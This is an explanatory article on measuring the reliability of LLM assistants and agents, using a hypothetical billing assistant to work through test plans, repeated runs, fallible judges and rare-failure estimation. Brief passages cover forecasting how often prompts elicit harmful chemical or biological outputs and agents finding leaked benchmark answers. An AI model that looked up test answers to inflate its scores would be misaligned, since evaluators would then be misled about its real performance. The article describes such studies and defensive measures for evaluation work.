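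AI agents that try to learn from their own mistakes show this pattern. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents streams of tasks they had previously failed and let them write down lessons from each new failure. The agents solved some of the failed tasks on a retry, but they rarely improved much on unseen tasks and sometimes got worse. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified, final scores on unseen tasks were no higher than at the start in four of five cases. The agents were never told which answers were right, so a human engineer with full test results might do better.

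Reusing a test set also causes trouble when nobody targets individual cases. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had an LLM propose changes to a program that classifies forest types, over 200 rounds, and used the same 2,000 examples each time to decide which changes to keep. With one common selection method, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. The reused set overstated the final improvement by an average of up to 0.47 percentage points. For the billing claim, an error that large would take up most of the gap between 1.8% and 2.5%. A larger test set reduces the noise but only postpones the problem, since the number of comparisons keeps growing (*PACE*, 2026).

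Sun and colleagues address this by telling the developer only whether a change was accepted and by demanding stronger evidence as the number of possible past decisions grows. Their method accepted no false improvements in these experiments, and the final programs were about as good as the best from the other methods. The billing company could apply the same reasoning to acceptance tests. If the supplier never sees the test conversations and learns only that a release failed, the company can allow three attempts on the same set by dividing the 5% risk by three. The zero-failure plan would then need 162 clean conversations instead of 119.

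Using fresh conversations for each attempt avoids overfitting, but every attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. If none of the supplier's fixes work and the true failure rate stays at 2.5%, the assistant has a 22% chance of passing the 119-test plan at least once in five attempts. Here too, the company should limit the number of attempts or divide the allowed risk of a false pass among them.

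It should also keep the earlier failures on record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright for safety-critical software that fails during such a test. They found it more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start again from zero. In the billing plans, which approach is stricter depends on when the failure happens. If the tenth conversation fails, a restart requires 119 more clean conversations, while the plan that allows one failure in 188 requires 178 more. If the hundredth fails, a restart still requires 119, but the plan that allows one failure requires only 88 more. A cautious buyer would therefore ask for whichever number is larger, plus a little extra to cover the second look.

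The supplier still needs to know whether a particular fix worked, and a targeted debug test can show this with few runs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) recommends the same for rare software bugs, which are much easier to check with a test that triggers them often. If the old assistant failed on 20% of foreign-currency disputes, 21 clean runs on new disputes of that kind would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate had fallen. Detecting the same improvement in ordinary conversations could take thousands of them. Once the fix passes the targeted test, the supplier can submit the new release for an acceptance test on unseen conversations.

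## Correcting for repeated runs, related cases and fallible judges

The test plans so far assume that every conversation is a separate random draw and that every verdict is correct. Suppose a supplier has only 20 test disputes, runs each one 100 times and reports 2,000 tests. If those 20 disputes happen to be easy, running them again won't reveal it.

### More tasks or more runs

With $N$ tasks and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

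$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the failure probability differs between tasks, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. They are the two parts into which $r(1-r)$ separated earlier. Extra runs shrink only the second part, while extra tasks shrink both.

Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance that lies between tasks. Then $NR$ runs are worth about

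$$\frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured $\rho$ by giving 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs of each. The median was 0.74. At that value, the supplier's 2,000 runs are worth 27 independent tests, and five runs of each dispute would already have been worth 25.

Repeated runs add so little information because a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating all the runs as independent therefore made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

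The same interval was about twice as wide as necessary for measuring performance on those 99 problems alone. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar result for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent failed every attempt on 83 tasks and succeeded every time on 10. The run-to-run standard deviation of its score was 1.75 percentage points by the binomial formula, but only 1.01 when estimated from the variation within tasks. A company that reruns a fixed set of conversations on each new release can therefore detect smaller changes than the binomial formula suggests, though only on those conversations.

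The best number of runs depends on costs. If a new task costs $c_p$ to prepare and each run costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

Suppose a billing conversation costs $10 to prepare, and each run costs $10 because a person reads the transcript. With $\rho$ at 0.74, $R^*$ is 0.6, so the company should run each conversation once. If automatic grading cut the cost of a run to $0.20, four runs would be best. Billing disputes may have a different $\rho$ from programming problems, but a pilot with two or three runs of each conversation would give the company a rough estimate of its own $\rho$.

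Adding more tasks of the same kind also helps only up to a point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of agent leaderboards, attributes about 33% of the variance in results to differences between tasks within a benchmark and another 26% to differences between benchmarks. Adding tasks to one benchmark does not average out the differences between benchmarks, just as testing the assistant on more duplicate-charge disputes would not show how it handles foreign currency.

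The simplest design for the billing claim is to draw 2,703 conversations separately and run each one once. Each result then includes both sources of chance, and the binomial bound needs no correction for repetition.

### The same task several times

Repeated runs are necessary when the claim itself is about repetition. The measure *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks:

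$$\text{pass}^k = \sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)^k.$$

Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on each of the others, for an average success rate of 90%. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row on one randomly drawn task, its pass^8, is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^8$, or 58%. The chance that it succeeds for all of eight customers with separately drawn tasks is the average raised to the eighth power, $0.9^8$, or only 43%.

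With few runs, raising each task's observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^$k$ on average. If $c$ of a task's $n$ runs succeed, an unbiased estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For three successes in five runs, this gives a pass^2 of 30%, whereas squaring the observed 60% gives 36%.

A related measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can recognise a good answer and discard the rest. It can be much higher than the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of an agent combining DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code on 107 operations research tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. Among the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one all three times. A customer with a billing question usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right,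 so pass@k would overstate the assistant's reliability.

### Five runs from each of 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues made repetition central to their study of agent reliability, which first appeared in February 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Their 12 metrics cover four areas:

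| Area | What the metrics measure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs repeat | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy | Faults injected with 20% probability; altered formats; five paraphrases |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score combining the two | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
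| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | GPT-4o reads the record of the run |

The overall score averages the first three areas. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the February version covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Agents often chose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and they handled broken tools better than reworded requests.

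Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for 15 models, which do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The four newest models in the tracker are noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

Reliability has grown slowly partly because of how it is scored. An agent that fails five tasks in six scores 0.69, which leaves little room to improve. *Outcome consistency* shows why. It scores each task $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the task's runs that succeed, so five failures in five runs score 1, the same as five successes. The tracker's least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and one with 79.1% accuracy has 0.81. A buyer should therefore always read consistency alongside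 accuracy.

The formula corrects the February version, which gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Princeton University also blocked three ways for agents to find the GAIA answers, including copies of the test online. The τ-bench results remain imprecise because, if $\rho$ were 0.74 there too, 130 runs of 26 tasks would provide only as much information as about 33 independent tests.

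Even so, repeated runs can show whether an agent's failures are tied to particular tasks, so Princeton University recommends reporting how much the results on each task vary across runs.

### Conversations that fail together

Different conversations can also be related. Customers may be asking about the same payment outage, or the assistant may have used the same outdated policy document all day. The formula for repeated runs works here too, with the group size in place of $R$. If 2,000 conversations fall into groups of 20 and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth

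$$\frac{2{,}000}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 690$$

independent conversations. That can reverse a decision. The earlier random sample of 2,000 conversations with 37 serious failures met the billing claim, but the same failure rate in 690 conversations has an upper bound of about 2.9%, which is too high.

The company can avoid most of this loss when it draws the sample. Far fewer conversations will fall in the same group if it chooses them at random from three months of logs than if it takes every conversation from one busy week. Zhao recommends recording which conversations share a customer, an incident, retrieved documents or serving conditions. Without those records, the company can't estimate the correlation.

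### When a perfect result becomes suspicious

An assessor may suspect that tests are related without knowing how. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* for this case. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and the method finds the least favourable full set of beliefs consistent with these. The model has two unknowns, the failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if $\lambda = x$, and failures cluster if $\lambda > x$.

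Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusions an assessor can draw from them. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is sure that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000, but one who allows a 0.35% chance of clustering can be that confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10.

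Additional clean tests can even reduce confidence. In a simplified, hypothetical version of the billing assistant example, the company begins with a 75% probability that the serious-failure rate is 1% and a 24% probability that it is 2.5%. The remaining 1% is the probability that the test is broken and passes everything, and that the assistant does not meet the claim. After 119 clean conversations, the company can be 91% confident that the claim is true. After 500, its confidence drops to 33%, because even an assistant with a 1% failure rate would almost certainly have failed by then, which makes a broken test the more likely explanation.

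Salako and Zhao found that a few failures can help, because they rule out the possibility that every test was bound to pass. Clean tests do not reduce confidence in this way for software simple enough to be perfect, such as some reactor protection systems, but nobody could plausibly claim that an LLM is perfect. The 1-in-10 result is a worst case, and an assessor can improve on it with evidence that the test works. For example, the billing company could insert conversations with known serious failures and check that the oracle flags them.

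### Errors that carry through a conversation

Within a conversation, an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to allow for this in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions without clearing the conversation between questions. They then used a *hidden Markov model*, which represents the conversation as moving between unseen states with different success rates. For Claude on reading questions, they fitted three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each state tended to persist from one question to the next. The interval for the estimated reliability was wider than when answers were treated as independent.

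The evidence that Claude's earlier answers affected its later ones is weak, however. A model with three hidden states predicted held-out results only marginally better than a model with one. Shuffling the answers into random order should have removed any such effect, but the interval widened slightly, from 21.8 to 22.8 percentage points. In a simulation with independent outcomes, the hidden-state model's interval was also more than five times as wide as HIP-LLM's. Much of the extra width may therefore come from the model's flexibility. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also caution that sequences of benchmark questions are not direct evidence about real conversations.

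The billing claim mostly avoids the problem because it counts whole conversations and the assistant's memory is cleared between them. A supplier that reported failures per reply would have to account for the problem.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The oracle may be wrong even when the sample of tasks is good. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks. A wrong answer key can also make an agent look consistently bad, because it marks the same correct answer as a failure on every run.

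Zhao cites evidence that model judges can favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output. Several judges may share a bias, so agreement between them does not show that they are right. In the agent study, Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge safety and left validation by people to future work. On the tracker, the agents' rates of compliance with the rules range from 67% to 99%. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs would give a flawless agent about 98%, so small differences near the top may be due to judge error.

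Suppose the billing assistant's true serious-failure rate is 1.8%, and an LLM judge catches 90% of serious failures but also flags 2% of other conversations. It will report

$$0.018 \times 0.90 + 0.982 \times 0.02 \approx 3.6\%,$$

twice the true rate, and more than half of its flags will be false. In general, if the judge catches a share $s$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of successes, the reported rate is $q = sr + f(1-r)$. Solving for the true rate gives

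$$r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

The correction is only as good as the values of $s$ and $f$. If the judge's false-alarm rate were really 1%, the same report of 3.6% would imply a true rate of 2.9%, and the assistant would not meet the claim. When the company estimates $q$, $s$ and $f$ from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q) + (1-r)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f) + r^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}{(s-f)^2}.$$

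With 2,703 conversations and a perfect judge, an observed failure rate of 1.8% has an upper bound of about 2.3%. With this judge and exactly known error rates, the bound rises to just under 2.5%. If the company instead estimated those error rates from 50 known failures and 500 known successes, the bound would be 3.1%, and the claim would fail. Nearly three-quarters of the variance would come from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because almost all conversations are successes.

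### Which conversations experts should read

Experts can remove the false alarms by reading every conversation that the judge flags. In this example there would be about 97, of which 44 would be real failures. The experts would also read a random 600 of the 2,606 unflagged conversations to look for missed failures. If they found one, the estimated failure rate would be

$$\frac{44}{2{,}703} + \frac{2{,}606}{2{,}703}\times\frac{1}{600} \approx 1.8\%.$$

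This takes 697 expert readings and estimates the rate about as precisely as having experts read 2,000 random conversations. An upper bound is harder to get, because the normal approximation, which gives about 2.3%, relies on a single missed failure. The safer method of dividing the 5% risk between the two parts gives 3.1%, so the company still could not accept the assistant. It could have experts read more unflagged conversations, or set the judge to flag more readily, since extra false alarms would only add reading time while missed failures widen the bound.

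The experts should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own, and a second expert should check some of their verdicts, since experts make mistakes too. The company also has to audit the judge separately on each important group of cases, because a judge that works well on duplicate charges may miss errors in currency conversion. Zhao recommends recording the version of the judge and its scoring rules separately from the version of the assistant. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in the assistant.

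Random judging errors affect pass^k especially badly. If a judge marked a random 2% of successful runs as failures, a perfect assistant would appear to have a pass^8 of only 85%. Judging each run three times and taking the majority verdict would remove most of these random errors, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

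## Supporting claims about rare failures

A few thousand test conversations can support the billing claim's 2.5% limit, but the worst failures need much lower limits. Suppose the company wants to show that the assistant reveals one customer's account details to another in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. By the zero-failure formula, it would need about 300,000 conversations without such a disclosure, which is 30 months of its traffic. For failures this rare, the company has to combine testing with other evidence or get more information from each test.

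### More testing than anyone can afford

Aviation faced this problem first. Airliner rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which means at most one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take over 340 years to log that many.

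Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot support claims that software will fail only very rarely, and Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that a system could be worse than required and still pass any test its maker could afford. Western aviation regulators avoid the problem by asking for evidence of good development practice instead of statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing, but usually for systems with less demanding reliability targets.

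Self-driving cars present a similar difficulty. In 2013, there were about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles driven in the US. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One fatality during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a major software update could make the earlier miles hard to use as evidence.

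### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify one, and the choice of prior affects the result most when the data contain few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao used for tests that may be correlated, asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to RAND's question in four steps:

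1. The assessor states an engineering goal $\epsilon$ and a confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets it. In the example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and $\theta$ is 90%.
2. The assessor says almost nothing else. The other 10% of belief could lie anywhere above the goal.
3. The method searches all the priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least confidence after testing. With no fatalities, it puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the 10% just above the claimed limit $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one.
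4. The method updates this worst prior with the $n$ clean miles.

The confidence that the fatality rate is within the limit is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

With $p$ at the human rate, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. But RAND's 95% describes how often a test would catch a car that was too dangerous, while the Bayesian 95% is a probability that depends on the assessor's beliefs. A reliability claim should specify which kind of confidence it uses.

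The required mileage depends heavily on the prior. The 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and someone who began at 95% would need no road testing at all. With a prior confidence of 10%, the requirement is 476 million miles, well above RAND's. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives.

To justify 90% confidence before the car has driven on a public road, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. It would avoid machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would also want to know how many similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults in long use. Simulated driving without failures could add some confidence.

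Even a modest doubt about whether a system is reliable can account for most of its estimated risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of certification going badly wrong in practice.

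The billing company could use the same method for disclosures to other customers, because the permission system that should prevent them is ordinary software outside the LLM. Suppose that code reviews, attempted break-ins and years of use in other products make the company 90% confident that the disclosure rate is at most one in a million. It would then need about 83,000 clean conversations instead of 300,000. At 50% confidence it would need 327,000, so using a weak prior would require more testing than using none. Good benchmark results for the LLM would be much weaker grounds for a 90% prior.

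### What a single failure does

The saving disappears if the self-driving car causes one fatality. The formula of Zhao and colleagues then requires about 1.6 billion miles for the same claim, compared with 435 million by the ordinary calculation. This is because the worst prior changes. Under the new one, a car that meets the goal would cause a death only once in $10^{15}$ miles, the lowest rate that the example allows, so a single death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

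The type of failure can also affect how much evidence a reliability claim needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that should intervene when a car's planned action is dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In an illustrative example, it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who knows which type of mistake it made needs about 10 trillion.

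Knowing the type of a failure can increase the amount of testing needed, because a sceptic can then suppose that good monitors almost never make that particular mistake. If the assessor's beliefs allow that type to be impossible in a good monitor, one such failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further success restores it. A record that omits the type hides this possibility, so a claim based on it can be dangerously optimistic even when the method is designed to be conservative.

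If the records don't include the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. The billing company can avoid the problem by recording how each disclosure happened, since a fault in the permission system and a stolen password justify different beliefs.

### Expanding in stages

A company can also start with a smaller claim. It can estimate the chance of getting through a limited period of use without a failure, rather than show that the failure rate is tiny. If no failure occurs in that period, the extra evidence supports a longer one. Bishop and colleagues (2022) give this practice a mathematical basis and call the amount of use that keeps the risk acceptable the *confidence horizon*.

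Suppose the billing company is 90% confident that its permission system has no fault that could cause a disclosure. If there is a fault, it causes disclosures at some unknown rate $q$. After $s$ clean conversations, the chance that the next $t$ are also clean is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^{s+t}}{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^s}.$$

The company doesn't know $q$, so it uses the value that makes this chance lowest. If $t$ is three times $s$, that lowest chance is 95%. After 10,000 clean tests, the company could therefore serve 30,000 conversations with at most a 5% risk of a disclosure. If all of those were clean, it could serve 120,000 more at the same risk. The total risk over all stages would never exceed 10%, the company's initial doubt. If its initial confidence were only 50%, the first stage would shrink to about 2,000 conversations.

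These stages are measured in conversations, so they pass faster as traffic grows. A stage of 30,000 conversations lasts three months at the company's current volume but six weeks if that volume doubles. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about a growing fleet of cars, and suggest controlling the fleet's growth to keep the risk within the chosen limit.

The argument also applies to aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. When an aircraft enters service, a regulator needs confidence in a small fleet for perhaps six months, rather than in all future flights, and can then use that experience to judge the next six.

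For AI agents, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a limited "canary" release after a candidate update passes its tests. The developer can restrict the new version's share of requests, the customers it serves and the tools it uses, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. But restoring the old version does not reverse what the agent has already done. If a faulty release disclosed one customer's details to another, the second customer would still know them even if the billing company withdrew the release within minutes.

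When a system is updated between stages, how much of the earlier record still counts depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, version A of a car has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no new miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than A needed from scratch, because the assessor's 90% confidence in meeting the goal applied to A, and for B the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

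The same difficulty arises when the environment changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous.

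### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An ordinary test records whether a prompt produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, estimates each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the $p(x)$ of the earlier formulas. A prompt that has never failed may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and a large deployment will include prompts that are more likely to produce a failure than any in the test.

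To forecast how bad those prompts will be, the method:

1. estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt;
2. converts it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises;
3. takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high;
4. extends the line to the much smaller share that matters in deployment.

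If $a$ and $b$ describe the fitted line, the score that only one prompt in $n$ reaches is the $\psi_n$ that satisfies

$$\ln(1/n) = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between those two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The straight line implies that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

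Extreme value theory partly supports the line, because the highest values from many different distributions follow a similar pattern. The theory does not guarantee that ten scores from a small test already follow that pattern, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested older Claude models on them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

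Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

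Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and checked for a keyword that indicated the behavior. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would elicit the behavior with a probability above 50%.

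Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which can be high even if no prompt is especially bad. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

For the billing assistant, running 1,000 conversations 500 times each would take 500,000 runs. If none produced a disclosure, there would be no scores to fit. The method therefore works better for failures that occasionally appear on the worst prompts than for failures that a permission system almost always blocks.

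### Searching where failures are likely

Like stratified sampling, *importance sampling* tests some cases more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. If $P(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. A failure on a case that the test made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth of an ordinary failure.

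Suppose the billing company wants to limit advice that costs a customer more than $1,000 to 1 in 100,000 conversations. Its staff suspect that such advice is more likely in disputes about large deposits, which make up 0.01% of conversations. The company tests 1,000 of these disputes and 1,000 ordinary conversations. The assistant gives such advice in 40 of the deposit disputes and in none of the ordinary conversations. Each failure has a weight of about 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 40 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 1 in 250,000. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably have included no deposit disputes.

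But suppose the assistant also gives such advice in 5% of disputes with a same-day deadline, which make up 0.1% of conversations. These failures alone add 1 in 20,000 to the true failure rate, five times the limit. The 1,000 ordinary conversations would include about one of these disputes, and there is a 95% chance that the test would show no failures on them. The company would then accept an assistant whose failure rate exceeds the limit.

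*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but most individual estimates are too low and a few are far too high. In the billing example, a single failure on a same-day dispute would raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. Including ordinary cases limits how much one failure can affect the estimate, which is why *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture. Even so, 1,000 ordinary conversations are unlikely to reveal a problem that affects 1 in 20,000.

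Researchers also use importance sampling on the answers to a single prompt. They generate answers with an altered model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 such samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct samples for most of the harmful requests tested. However, 10,000 direct samples are too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where direct sampling would take too many samples to serve as a check.

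*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered one. The method periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem, from the model's internal activity, to be heading for a failure. It was more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, but it could still sample too few answers that look harmless until their last sentence. A precise estimate for one prompt also doesn't measure how often customers send prompts like it.

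A company can estimate the chance that its next test will reveal a new type of failure. The Good–Turing method does this by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 2,000 random billing conversations revealed five types of failure only once each, the estimate would be 5/2,000, or 0.25%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound. A developer can check the bound after every test and stop testing whenever it is low enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than one based on Good–Turing.

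A developer can count a failure as new if none of its existing fixes would prevent it, which makes the bound useful for deciding when to stop looking for problems. But the number of tests limits how low the bound can go. Even if 2,000 conversations reveal no failures, an undiscovered type could still affect about 1 in 700 conversations.

### How closely the tests must match use

Each method depends on a different match between the evidence and the deployment. The billing examples are hypothetical.

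| Method | What has to match | How the billing company could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The tests follow the operational profile, and the evidence for the prior concerns the system under test | It reviewed the permission system before the supplier rewrote it |
| Staged deployment | Each new stage resembles the earlier ones | It starts with long-standing customers and then adds people with newly merged accounts |
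| Extreme-value forecasting | Test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, and the straight line continues | Fraudsters adjust their messages after seeing the assistant's replies |
| Importance sampling | The tester knows how common each case is and samples every important kind of failure | It overlooks same-day deadlines |
| Bound on new failure types | Tests are independent draws from real use, or the tester can correct for a known difference | It tests in a quiet month and launches in the holiday season |

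The rarer the failure, the smaller the mismatch between tests and deployment that can invalidate the claim. If the tests leave out a type of dispute that makes up 0.1% of conversations, a 1% failure rate on those disputes is enough to reach the limit of 1 in 100,000. Testing on real past conversations can reduce such gaps, but a simulated deployment of ordinary size will still miss most failures this rare.

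## Testing on realistic inputs before release

The test plans so far work only if the assistant behaves in testing as it would with customers. Suppose the billing company tests release 1.4 on the right mix of disputes, but the policy search in its test environment never fails. In real use, the search sometimes times out on busy afternoons, and the assistant then answers from memory and gives the wrong refund deadline. Running more conversations in the test environment would never reveal the problem.

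### What each kind of test leaves out

Testing inside the live system would avoid this gap, but it can harm the people using the system. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles this trade-off when it changes its content recommendation system. An imitation of a service may not reproduce how services affect one another, while a full copy needs current data, matching settings and sometimes scarce hardware. Meta therefore replays recorded requests through the old and new versions, and lets some of the resulting calls reach live services.

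Even real requests can behave differently on replay. One of Meta's replays repeatedly crashed a live ranking service by triggering a bug that appeared only when a request timed out at a particular moment. Requests that had finished normally the first time could trigger it on replay, because replay changed the queues and response times. In another case, a changed ranking service sent malformed data to a live prediction service, whose machines then couldn't serve anyone until engineers restarted them. Meta now sends replayed calls to isolated copies of its services where it can. In 90 days, the copies of its ranking service crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the machines that served users.

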